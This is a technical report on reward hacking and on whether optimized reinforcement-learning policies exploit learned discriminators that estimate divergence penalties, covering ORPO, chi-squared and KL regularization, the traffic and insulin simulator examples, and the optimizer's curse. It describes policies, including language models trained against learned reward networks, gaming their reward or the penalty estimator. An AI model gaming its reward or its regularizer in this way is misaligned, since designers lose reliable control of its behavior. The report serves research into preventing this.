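# Can optimized policies exploit the learned estimators meant to regularize them?

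## What is penalized, and why a network has to estimate it

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the program observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns states into actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number just below 1.

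Many training methods also restrain the policy by subtracting from its score a penalty that grows as the policy departs from an older, trusted one, called the reference policy. Sometimes a formula gives the penalty. When the penalty can't be computed, a second neural network, trained alongside the policy, estimates it. Because optimization favors whatever scores well, it may push the policy toward behavior whose penalty the second network underestimates.

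### Why a policy needs a restraint

Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they reward something easier to measure. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, give the example of a recommender system meant to serve its users' well-being. Because well-being is hard to measure, engineers use clicks or watch time instead. The reward used in training is called the proxy reward, and what the designers care about is called the true reward.

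Their traffic experiment is an example of reward hacking, where a policy improves the proxy but worsens the outcome the designers want. On a simulated highway with an on-ramp, a learned policy controls a few of the cars and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The designers want short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. Small policy networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the merging car on the ramp and left it there. Average speed rose because the cars on the highway greatly outnumber those on the ramp and no longer had to brake for merging cars. Average commute time also rose because the people on the ramp were stuck there.

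Average speed was still a sensible choice, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this kind of correlation. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward below the reference policy's. In the paper's version of the traffic task, the reference policy imitated the human-driving model and had a true reward of about −2,280. A policy trained on average speed with no restraint ended at about −57,380.

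The correlation puts no limit on what happens elsewhere. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, stress that proxy and true reward may diverge arbitrarily in regions the reference policy does not visit, which are the regions an optimizer might exploit. Human drivers hardly ever park on an on-ramp. A penalty for going where they do not go would have kept the car moving, and this is the reasoning behind objectives of the form

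$$\text{maximize}\quad J(\pi,\tilde R)\;-\;\lambda\,D(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $J(\pi,\tilde R)$ is the discounted proxy reward that policy $\pi$ collects, $D$ is some measure of its distance from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty on that distance.

### Measuring how far one policy is from another

To compare two policies by where they go, one needs a record of where each goes. The occupancy measure is that record:

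$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{s_t=s,\;a_t=a\}\Big].$$

A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of state-action pairs it visits over many runs, with later steps weighted less and the weights scaled to add up to one. The policy's return is the average reward under this measure, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every reward function, including the true one, which nobody has been able to write down. This makes it attractive to keep the occupancy measure fixed.

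In this report, the density ratio at a point is the optimized policy's occupancy measure divided by the reference policy's, so a high value means the optimized policy is far from the reference there. Suppose the merging car has only two states, moving and standing. It stands 10% of the time under the reference policy and 50% of the time under the optimized policy. The density ratio is then 5 for standing and about 0.56 for moving.

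A divergence condenses these ratios into a single number. The general recipe, as Xu, Wei and Ma (2025) set it out in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, is to apply a convex function $\phi$ with $\phi(1)=0$ to the ratio $u$ at every point and average the results under the reference. Taking $\phi(u)=u\log u$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $\phi(u)=(u-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence. Both have a simpler form as averages over the optimized policy's own visits:

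$$D_{\text{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\Big],\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\Big[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{ref}}}-1\Big].$$

For the car, KL is 0.5 × ln 0.56 + 0.5 × ln 5, or 0.51. Chi-squared is 0.5 × (0.56 − 1) + 0.5 × (5 − 1), or 1.78. The Jensen–Shannon divergence takes a detour. It mixes the two distributions half and half, measures the KL divergence of each from the mixture, and averages the two results. The mixture here stands 30% of the time, and the answer is 0.10. Now let the reference policy stand less and less, while the optimized policy goes on standing half the time:

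| Reference stands | Density ratio when standing | KL | Chi-squared | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 5 | 0.51 | 1.78 | 0.10 |
| 1% of the time | 50 | 1.61 | 24.3 | 0.19 |
| never | infinite | infinite | infinite | 0.22 |

Chi-squared heavily penalizes visits to a state that the reference policy almost never visits. The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' visit frequencies. Jensen–Shannon penalizes such visits only slightly and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. Laidlaw and colleagues favor chi-squared for its severity. Jensen–Shannon matters because *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) minimizes this divergence between a learner and the expert it copies.

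### When the exact ratio is available

Language models are the main case in which a restraint needs no learned estimator. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each token it computes a probability for every possible continuation. Run the same text through the optimized model and the reference model, and the penalty at token $t$ is a subtraction:

$$\beta\,(\log p_t-\log q_t),$$

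where $p_t$ is the probability that the optimized model gives to the token it wrote, $q_t$ the probability that the reference model gives to the same token after the same text, and $\beta$ the weight. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this as the usual form in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the proxy reward is itself a network trained on people's preferences. The reason it gives is that a policy which maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit that network's errors. Such penalties are still in wide use, also as a way to stop a model from losing older abilities while it learns new ones, the concern of *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

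This penalty compares action distributions: what each model would write next, given the same text. It does not mention occupancy at all. For single-response training that costs nothing, as Laidlaw and colleagues prove in an appendix. The prompt $x$ comes from a dataset, with a probability $\mu_0(x)$ that does not depend on which model answers, so the occupancy of prompt and response $y$ together is $\mu_0(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$. In the ratio of two such products the prompt's probability cancels:

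$$\frac{\mu_\pi(x,y)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(x,y)}=\frac{\mu_0(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu_0(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The two kinds of divergence are therefore equal for KL, chi-squared and every other divergence defined in the same way. If each token counts as a separate action, the appendix still proves equality for KL, provided that the environment is deterministic and only one sequence of actions leads to each state. Text generation meets both conditions because the state is the sequence of tokens so far.

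Few other environments do. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two divergences to differ for language models too, once developers trained them over long conversations or with tools. This depends largely on how the state is defined. If the state is the whole transcript, including tool outputs, then the probability of each tool output given the preceding text is the same under both models and cancels, as the prompt's did. If the state is something outside the transcript, such as the contents of a database that many different transcripts could have produced, the subtraction no longer gives the ratio.

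The KL divergence between two models is a sum over every response they could write, so in practice everyone estimates it from samples, even when the log-probabilities are exact. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, examine the simplest estimator, which averages the log-ratio over sampled responses. It is right on average, but it has high variance and can come out negative, which a true KL divergence never does. For example, a response with probability 0.20 under the optimized model and 0.25 under the reference contributes ln 0.8, or −0.22. They instead compute the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position of a sampled response, which never increases the variance and in their experiments reduced it substantially.

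*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that an unbiased estimate of the divergence can still produce a biased gradient, depending on where the code inserts the estimate. The gradient is the direction in which training moves the policy. Subtracting the simplest estimator from the reward gives a gradient that is correct on average, but if the same estimator is added directly to the training loss, its expected gradient is zero, so on average the penalty doesn't restrain the policy. Using a second popular estimator in the reward made training collapse.

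So restraints on language models do fail. But in these cases the log-ratio of any particular response is computed exactly from the two models' log-probabilities, without a separate trained network to estimate it. Optimization therefore can't find a class of responses whose distance from the reference is understated.

### When only samples are available

Outside text, small differences in action can add up to large differences in outcome. Laidlaw and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which the policy doses insulin and the proxy reward depends partly on insulin's price. One policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference would at each decision, and the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on action distributions measures only the small difference in doses.

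In a simplified version of a construction from their proofs, a policy starts in a good state and at each step may slip into a bad state that it never leaves. If the reference policy slips with probability 1% per step, the optimized policy with probability 2%, and γ is 0.99, the discounted share of time in the bad state rises from 50% to 66%. The KL divergence between the two state distributions is then 0.057, more than forty times the average KL divergence between the action distributions, which is 0.0013. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for any penalty on action distributions of the kind defined above, however it is scaled, there is some environment and some correlated proxy for which a policy improves the penalized objective but lowers the true reward. This is a worst-case result, so a heavy enough action penalty may still prevent reward hacking in a particular environment. In some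 of their environments, though, they had difficulty finding a weight that did so and still let the policy improve on the reference.

The natural response is to penalize occupancy directly, but occupancy can't be calculated exactly. The probability of reaching a state is a sum over all the paths that lead to it, and each path's probability depends on the environment's dynamics. A traffic simulator produces a next state without giving the probabilities of the other possible next states, and the number of states may be infinite. However, a simulator can easily provide samples of occupancy by running both policies and recording the states they visit.

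In other settings, the reference exists only as samples. Recordings of human drivers show what the drivers did, but there is no network to query for the probability of other actions. The same can happen with text. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) train a small classifier to separate written demonstrations from the policy's responses, using eight features such as helpfulness, length and topic. They also keep the ordinary KL penalty toward a reference model, so a single training run can contain one comparison that a network has to learn and another that the software computes from log-probabilities.

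### From a classifier to a density ratio

A classifier can recover a density ratio without anyone estimating either density. Pool equal numbers of state-action pairs from the two policies and train a network to tell which policy each pair came from. This network is the discriminator. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability that a pair $x=(s,a)$ came from the optimized policy is

$$P(\text{optimized}\mid x)=\frac{\tfrac12\,\mu_\pi(x)}{\tfrac12\,\mu_\pi(x)+\tfrac12\,\mu_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

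Divide this by the probability of the opposite answer, and the denominators and the halves drop out:

$$\frac{P(\text{optimized}\mid x)}{P(\text{reference}\mid x)}=\frac{\mu_\pi(x)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

The classifier's odds equal the density ratio, so its logit, the logarithm of the odds, equals the log density ratio. Such networks output the logit before converting it to a probability. In the two-state example, the car is standing in 50 of 100 observations from the optimized policy and 10 of 100 from the reference. The best classifier therefore assigns a standing car a probability of 50/60 of coming from the optimized policy, which is odds of 5 to 1.

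Unequal sample sizes change the odds. If the reference sample had 300 observations, it would contain 30 standing cars, and the odds would fall to 5 to 3. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of the sample sizes restores the ratio of 5, and *E-valuator* (2025) writes out this correction in full. The derivation is old and widely known. It appears in statistics, for instance in *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025), and in imitation learning, where *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) assumes equal class frequencies so that no correction is needed.

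Ordinary classifier training aims at exactly this solution. Laidlaw and colleagues train their discriminator $\hat d$ to minimize the logistic loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[\log(1+e^{-\hat d(x)})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log(1+e^{\hat d(x)})\big].$$

At a single point $x$ the loss is $\mu_\pi\log(1+e^{-\hat d})+\mu_{\text{ref}}\log(1+e^{\hat d})$, and setting its derivative to zero gives $e^{\hat d}=\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}$.

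All of this describes the best possible classifier, but a real one is a network fitted to finite samples, so its estimates are poorly constrained where samples are scarce. Xu and colleagues point out that the ratio is undefined wherever the denominator distribution has no mass. They also note that, even with two one-dimensional normal distributions, an estimated ratio can fall far below its true value where the numerator has mass and the denominator has almost none. If the optimized policy is the numerator and the reference policy is the denominator, the ratio can be underestimated exactly where the optimized policy has strayed from the reference. Nothing was optimizing against their estimator, so the result shows that the error occurs but not whether optimization would push a policy toward it.

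Papers differ in which distribution they put in the numerator of the ratio, so it helps to check each one's convention. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, the discriminator's output is high for the learner, and its logarithm is the policy's cost. Wiliński and colleagues train their discriminator to be high for the expert, and its logarithm is the policy's reward. Shah and colleagues put the reference model in the numerator. Inverting the ratio changes 5 into 0.2 and flips the sign of the logarithm, so a penalty that is too low under one convention corresponds to a reward that is too high under the other.

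### Exploiting the estimator and exploiting the reward

Write $\hat D$ for the estimated divergence and $D$ for the true one. Training maximizes the proxy reward minus the estimated penalty, which splits into two parts:

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\hat D=\big[J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda D\big]+\lambda\,(D-\hat D).$$

The bracket is the objective the designers intended. The last term is a bonus that is positive wherever the estimated penalty is lower than the true one. Estimator exploitation means that a policy gains objective value from this bonus because it goes where the penalty is underestimated. Suppose that standing on the ramp earns 1.0 of extra proxy reward and that λ is 1. With a KL penalty and a density ratio of 5, the correct penalty for that state is ln 5, or 1.61, so standing there gives a net loss of 0.61. If the discriminator's logit there is 0.4, the estimated penalty is only 0.4,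 and standing there gives a net gain of 0.6.

A policy exploits an estimator's error only if the estimate is too low by more for some behaviors than for others, and optimization has led the policy to behaviors where the gap is large. An estimate that is too low by the same amount for every policy doesn't change how policies compare, so it doesn't affect behavior.

Exploiting the task reward is a separate failure that can happen even with a perfect estimator. With λ = 0.5, the correct penalty for standing still is 0.8, less than the reward of 1.0, so the car stops even though the reported penalty is accurate. The designers set λ too low, and raising it fixes the problem. When the estimate itself is too low, raising λ increases the bonus $\lambda(D-\hat D)$ along with the penalty. The estimator can also be exploited without any reward hacking, since a policy could drift further than its penalty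 indicates even if the proxy matches the true reward perfectly.

In both failures the car stands on the ramp and the true reward falls, so the fall in reward doesn't show which failure occurred. Telling them apart requires measuring the divergence again, either by exact calculation or with a new classifier that was not used to train the policy.

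## How a discriminator's output becomes part of the reward

Laidlaw and colleagues built an algorithm around the occupancy penalty and named it occupancy-regularized policy optimization, or ORPO. (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization, an unrelated method for language models, has the same acronym.) Its objective is

$$\text{maximize}\quad J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

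Here $r$ is the correlation between proxy and true reward over the reference policy's visits, and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward over the same visits. A proxy that correlates strongly with the true reward needs little regularization. Nobody knows $r$, because it depends on the true reward, so Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of weights, in most environments from $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ down to $\sigma_{\tilde R}/100$.

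### From one number to a reward for every step

Reinforcement learning needs a reward at each step, whereas chi-squared is a single number for the whole policy. The gradient provides the conversion. Chi-squared equals $\sum\mu_\pi^2/\mu_{\text{ref}}-1$, and its derivative with respect to $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is twice the density ratio. The square root contributes a factor of $1/(2\sqrt{\chi^2})$, and the twos cancel:

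$$\nabla\Big(J-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}\Big)=\sum_{s,a}\nabla\mu_\pi(s,a)\Big[\tilde R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\,\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}\Big].$$

This is the gradient of an ordinary return, with the bracket in place of the reward. A standard algorithm can therefore optimize the whole objective if it receives the bracket as its reward. Both the ratio and chi-squared are unknown, and ORPO takes both from the discriminator $\hat d$, whose logit estimates the log density ratio. One iteration goes as follows:

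1. Run the current policy and record a batch of trajectories, the sequences of states and actions from each run.
2. Run the reference policy and record as many more.
3. Train the discriminator on the two batches by gradient descent on the logistic loss.
4. Estimate chi-squared as $\widehat{\chi^2}$, the mean of $e^{\hat d}-1$ over the current policy's batch.
5. Replace each proxy reward in that batch with
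$$R'(s,a)=\tilde R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\widehat{\chi^2}}}\big(e^{\hat d(s,a)}-1\big).$$
6. Update the policy on the altered batch with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far a policy moves in one update.

The next iteration begins with new trajectories. The paper's main text subtracts $e^{\hat d}$ in step 5, without the −1. The two versions differ by the same amount at every step of the batch, so the choice between them doesn't change how policies compare when runs never end, as the theory assumes.

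Under the reference policy, the density ratio has mean 1 and variance equal to the chi-squared divergence. The penalty in step 5 is therefore λ times the number of standard deviations by which the ratio at that point exceeds its mean. For the car that stands 10% of the time under the reference policy and 50% under the optimized policy, the chi-squared divergence is 16/9 and its square root is 4/3. The penalty for standing is λ(5 − 1)/(4/3), or 3λ. Moving, which the optimized policy does less often than the reference, receives a bonus of λ/3. Averaged over the optimized policy's visits, the net penalty is 4λ/3, which equals the penalty in the objective.

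The KL version of ORPO changes only the reward:

$$R'(s,a)=\tilde R(s,a)-\lambda\,\hat d(s,a).$$

Standing now lowers the reward by 1.61λ, and moving raises it by 0.59λ. If the logit is too low by 1, the KL penalty falls by λ. In the chi-squared version, the same error divides the estimated ratio by 2.7, so the penalty falls far more where the ratio is large.

### A guarantee about the true divergence

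The square root in the objective comes from Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues, which bounds from below how much the true reward improves on the reference policy's:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right).$$

For the proof, let $Z$ and $\tilde Z$ be the true and proxy rewards, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Under that policy, $\tilde Z-rZ$ has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching from the reference policy to the optimized one can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. So the average of $\tilde Z-rZ$ under the optimized policy is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, and solving for the average of $Z$ gives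 the theorem.

The theorem requires the optimized policy to visit only state-action pairs that the reference policy visits with nonzero probability. Otherwise, the true chi-squared is infinite and the bound is useless. The discriminator doesn't enforce this condition. A network will normally output a finite logit even for a pair that the reference never visits, so $\widehat{\chi^2}$ is finite and the formula gives a bound that looks valid for a policy the theorem doesn't cover.

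Even where the condition holds, the $\chi^2$ in the theorem is the true divergence. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, so that $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is 0.6, and the optimized policy has raised the proxy reward by 2 standard deviations. Let the true chi-squared be 25 and the discriminator's estimate 4:

$$\frac{2-0.6\times5}{0.8}=-1.25,\qquad\qquad\frac{2-0.6\times2}{0.8}=+1.0.$$

An engineer using the estimate would wrongly conclude that the theorem guarantees a rise of at least 1 standard deviation in the true reward. With the true chi-squared, the theorem allows a fall of as much as 1.25 standard deviations. The true reward may still have risen, since a negative bound doesn't prove harm. For this proxy gain, the bound is positive only if the true chi-squared is below about 11.1.

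Liu and colleagues derive a sharper bound by working out the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. In the same units it is

$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2},$$

where $g$ is the proxy gain. It improves the honest figure slightly, from −1.25 to −1.15. But with the estimate of 4 it promises a gain of 1.6, so the better theorem makes the false assurance worse.

The paper's appendix also gives a lower bound for checking the estimate. The true chi-squared is at least the square of the proxy gain, because a policy can't collect much more proxy reward without shifting its visits. If the gain is 2, an estimate of 3 must therefore be too low. An estimate of 4 equals the bound, so it could be correct only if the policy had shifted its visits exactly in proportion to the proxy reward, which a real policy is unlikely to do.

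Laidlaw and colleagues remark that one can test empirically whether the bound exceeds zero, which requires values for $r$ and chi-squared. If the chi-squared value comes from the discriminator used in training, the test is affected by the discriminator's errors, and training has rewarded the policy for keeping that estimate small. A bound that stays below zero is not very informative either, because they construct environments in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive bound, even with the exact divergence.

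### Where error enters the loop

The first source of error is the limited size of the batches. In the traffic simulator, each batch holds 40,000 steps. If the reference policy stands still on a clear ramp once in 100,000 steps and the optimized policy does so half the time, the true ratio is 50,000. But if the steps were independent, about two in three reference batches would contain no such event. Those batches would look the same if the true ratio were five million, so the logit then depends on how the network extrapolates.

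Liu and colleagues prove that the sampling error in the estimated ratio shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of samples. At that rate, halving the error takes sixteen times as much data. The proof assumes independent samples, ratios between two fixed positive limits, a network that can represent the true log ratio, and training that reaches the lowest possible loss on the batch. The result also applies to the error averaged over the reference policy's visits, while ORPO uses an average over the optimized policy's visits. A state that the reference policy almost never enters hardly affects the first average but may dominate the second. The error in the second average can therefore be larger by a factor of up to the largest ratio allowed.

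Step 3 adds error if the discriminator gets too little training. An untrained discriminator outputs roughly 0 everywhere, so the ratio is about 1 and the policy gets almost no penalty wherever it goes. Its logistic loss is about 2 ln 2, or 1.39. Liu and colleagues found that with the original ORPO code, the loss in the traffic environment stayed around 1.4 throughout training. When they raised the number of passes over each batch to 200, the loss fell from about 1.4 to below 0.2 within a single iteration.

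A flat loss doesn't by itself show that the discriminator is undertrained. A perfect discriminator also has a loss of 1.39 when the two policies behave identically, and in the traffic environment ORPO starts from a copy of the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues also found evidence against undertraining in the glucose simulator, where the discriminator's output matched the exact log ratio well for a policy that ORPO had trained. Both findings may be right. Undertraining looks like a serious problem in traffic and perhaps a smaller one in glucose, where Liu and colleagues got little improvement from very long discriminator training and stopped it early. Training the discriminator for longer raised total training time from about 5 hours to 10 in traffic, and from 7 to 37 in glucose.

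The discriminator's capacity matters too. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same small network, with two hidden layers of 256 units, in all four environments that needed one. Suppose such a network can't distinguish a car standing in a queue from a car standing on a clear ramp:

| | Reference policy | Optimized policy | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in a queue | 9.9% | 5% | 0.51 |
| Standing on a clear ramp | 0.1% | 45% | 450 |
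| Both together | 10% | 50% | 5 |

At best, such a network assigns a ratio of 5 to every standing car. The estimated chi-squared is then 1.78, while the true value is about 202. Merging states can never raise a divergence of this kind, because the function $\phi$ that defines it is convex, so this error always makes the penalty too low.

Steps 5 and 6 introduce a delay. ORPO computes the altered rewards once, and PPO then makes several passes over the batch while the policy changes. If an update raises the share of time spent standing from 10% to 20%, the ratio for standing rises from 1 to 2, but the penalty stays at zero, the value for a ratio of 1, throughout the update. The discriminator can correct this only in the next iteration. Because PPO keeps each update small, the delay alone shouldn't do much damage. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried training the policy before the discriminator,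 which makes the ratios one iteration older. Results became much more variable in a pandemic simulator but changed little elsewhere.

To keep training stable, Laidlaw and colleagues clip the penalty to a fixed range and drop the top and bottom 1% of values when they estimate chi-squared. Once the penalty reaches its limit, a larger ratio does not increase it.

An error in $\widehat{\chi^2}$ has a less obvious effect because step 5 divides by its square root. If every value of $e^{\hat d}-1$ is a quarter of what it should be, the penalty is half of what it should be, because the divisor is also too small and partly cancels the error. Almost none of the error cancels when it affects only states that contribute little to $\widehat{\chi^2}$. A badly fitted discriminator can also give a mean of $e^{\hat d}$ below 1, which is impossible for the true ratio and makes the formula take the square root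 of a negative number.

### Critics that maximize a lower bound

Research on generative models offers another way to estimate a divergence from samples. *f-GAN* (2016) trains a generator, a network that produces samples such as images, to minimize its divergence from real data. A second network, the critic, estimates that divergence. *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020) gives a simple derivation. A convex function lies on or above each of its tangent lines, so for a true ratio $k$ and any guess $u$,

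$$\phi(k)\ge\phi(u)+(k-u)\,\phi'(u).$$

Let the critic supply a guess $u(x)$ at every point, and average over the reference distribution:

$$D_\phi\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[\phi'(u)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[u\,\phi'(u)-\phi(u)\big].$$

We can estimate both averages from samples. The critic is trained to maximize the right-hand side, and the two sides are equal only when $u$ is the true ratio everywhere. For chi-squared, the bound becomes $2\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[u]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[u^2]-1$, which is lower than the true divergence by the mean squared error of $u$ under the reference.

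ORPO does something different. It fits the ratio with one loss and then inserts the result into the formula for chi-squared. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) points out that inserting a discriminator's ratio in this way gives only an approximation, which may be too high or too low. The car with two states shows the difference:

| Estimated ratio, standing | Estimated ratio, moving | ORPO's formula | Lower bound |
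|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (correct) | 0.56 (correct) | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 3.56 | 0 |

The same paper shows how to turn a discriminator's logit into a true lower bound on KL, which in this report's notation is $1+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\hat d]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[e^{\hat d}]$. ORPO's KL penalty uses only the middle term. The other two cancel when the estimated ratio $e^{\hat d}$ averages 1 over the reference policy's visits, as the true ratio must. Anyone running ORPO could check this average on the reference batch with very little extra computation.

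The logistic loss gives a bound of this type on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is at least ln 2 minus half the loss. A loss of 1.4, as in the original traffic runs, therefore provides no evidence that the policies differ. A loss of 0.2 would mean the divergence is at least 0.59, out of a maximum of 0.69, if the discriminator does as well on samples it wasn't trained on.

A lower bound is unsafe as a penalty because it can understate the divergence. A small value may mean that the policy is close to the reference, or only that the critic is poor. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (2020) describes the conflict in generative models, where the critic must raise the bound to give an accurate estimate while the generator trains to lower the divergence. An upper bound would be safer, because keeping it small also keeps the true divergence small. In *Variational f-divergence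 Minimization* (2019), generative models trained by minimizing an upper bound had slightly better fits and more stable training than those trained with *f-GAN*, which uses a lower bound. The upper bound was also closer to the true divergence. However, unlike a policy under ORPO, those models had no separate reward drawing them away from the data.

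## Why optimization favors states where the penalty is too low

Training moves the policy toward whatever scores well, and a penalty that is too low raises the score. The policy therefore favors states with understated penalties, whereas a policy moving at random would encounter overstated and understated penalties about equally often if the errors averaged out to zero. This selection effect is the first reason to expect exploitation. The others are that some estimators err mostly on the low side and that the policy keeps moving after the estimator has stopped learning. Each of these claims holds under some conditions, but they don't settle whether policies can exploit the estimator, because ORPO and similar methods keep retraining it on the policy's own behavior.

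### Picking a winner from noisy scores

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the selection effect for ordinary decisions. An analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate may be right on average, but the winning estimate tends to be too high, because a favorable error helps an option to win. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a one-line proof. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\hat v_i$ its estimate, let $w$ be the winner and let $b$ be the option that is truly best. Then

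$$\hat v_w-v_w\;\ge\;\hat v_w-v_b\;\ge\;\hat v_b-v_b.$$

The first step holds because no option is truly better than $b$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $w$. The right-hand side averages zero, so the winner's error averages zero or more.

The error in the highest estimate depends on the number of options. If the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average with three options and by 1.54 with ten. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives 3.24 for 1,000 options and 4.87 for a million. The average grows slowly because it can't exceed $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ for $n$ options, an upper bound listed in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

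For a regularized policy, the options are different behaviors, and the estimate is the proxy reward minus the estimated penalty. The proxy reward is known, so if the winning score is too high, the estimated penalty must be too low. If a KL penalty has a weight of 1 and the errors in the logits have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 1,000 equally good behaviors has a logit about 3.2 too low, so its true density ratio is about 25 times the estimated one.

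This doesn't necessarily make the policy worse. If the 1,000 behaviors are equally good under the intended objective, choosing any of them does no harm, although the policy has drifted further than its penalty indicates. If they differ, the error can lead optimization to choose a worse one. Even when one behavior is truly better than the other 999 by two standard deviations of the error, optimization chooses it only about 12% of the time.

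Larger differences between the options weaken the effect, but less than the original paper reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the paper gave an average error of 0.22, whereas direct calculation gives 0.54. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* that paper, traced the incorrect results for unequal options to a mistake in their simulation.

Correlated errors matter more here because they reduce the bias from selection. If two estimates always have the same error, picking the higher one adds no bias. A neural network tends to make similar errors in similar states, so a policy choosing among a million states may have only a few dozen independent chances of finding a lucky error. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the average error of the option picked from 1,000 falls from 3.2 to about 1.0. The policy also can't select a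 state as freely as an analyst selects an option. It must pass through other states to get there, and the errors along the way partly cancel.

### Which way the errors lean

The optimizer's curse can occur even when the individual estimates are unbiased. Critics trained to maximize a lower bound on a divergence add a bias of their own. *The Inductive Bias of Restricted f-GANs* (2018) defines the restricted divergence, which such a critic estimates, as the highest value of the bound that any function in the critic's class $H$ can reach. The true divergence is the highest value that any function at all can reach, so with unlimited data, a critic limited to $H$ can understate the divergence but never overstate it.

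How far the estimate understates the divergence depends on what the critic can distinguish. For example, suppose the critic's output is a straight-line function of a car's speed. The reference policy always drives at 50 km/h, while the optimized policy stands still half the time and drives at 100 km/h the other half. The true divergence is infinite because the two policies have no speed in common, but the restricted divergence for this kind of critic is zero because their average speeds are equal. The policy can therefore change its speeds in any way that keeps the average at 50 km/h without being penalized.

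A rich enough class eliminates the shortfall. *Variational Wasserstein gradient flow* (2021) proves a limit on the shortfall when the class contains a close approximation to every function the bound might need. The proof requires the function $\phi$ that defines the divergence to be strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never falls below some positive number. The $\phi$ for chi-squared meets this condition, but the one for KL doesn't because its curvature approaches zero at large ratios.

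None of this carries over to ORPO, whose estimate isn't a lower bound and can be too high even with unlimited data. Take three positions along a ramp. The reference policy spends a third of its time at each, and the optimized policy spends 2%, 40% and 58%. Suppose the discriminator is so simple that its logit must change by the same amount from each position to the next. Minimizing the logistic loss then gives these ratios:

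| Position | True ratio | Fitted ratio | Correct KL penalty | Estimated KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.06 | 0.23 | −2.81 | −1.45 |
| Second | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.18 | −0.33 |
| Third | 1.74 | 2.19 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

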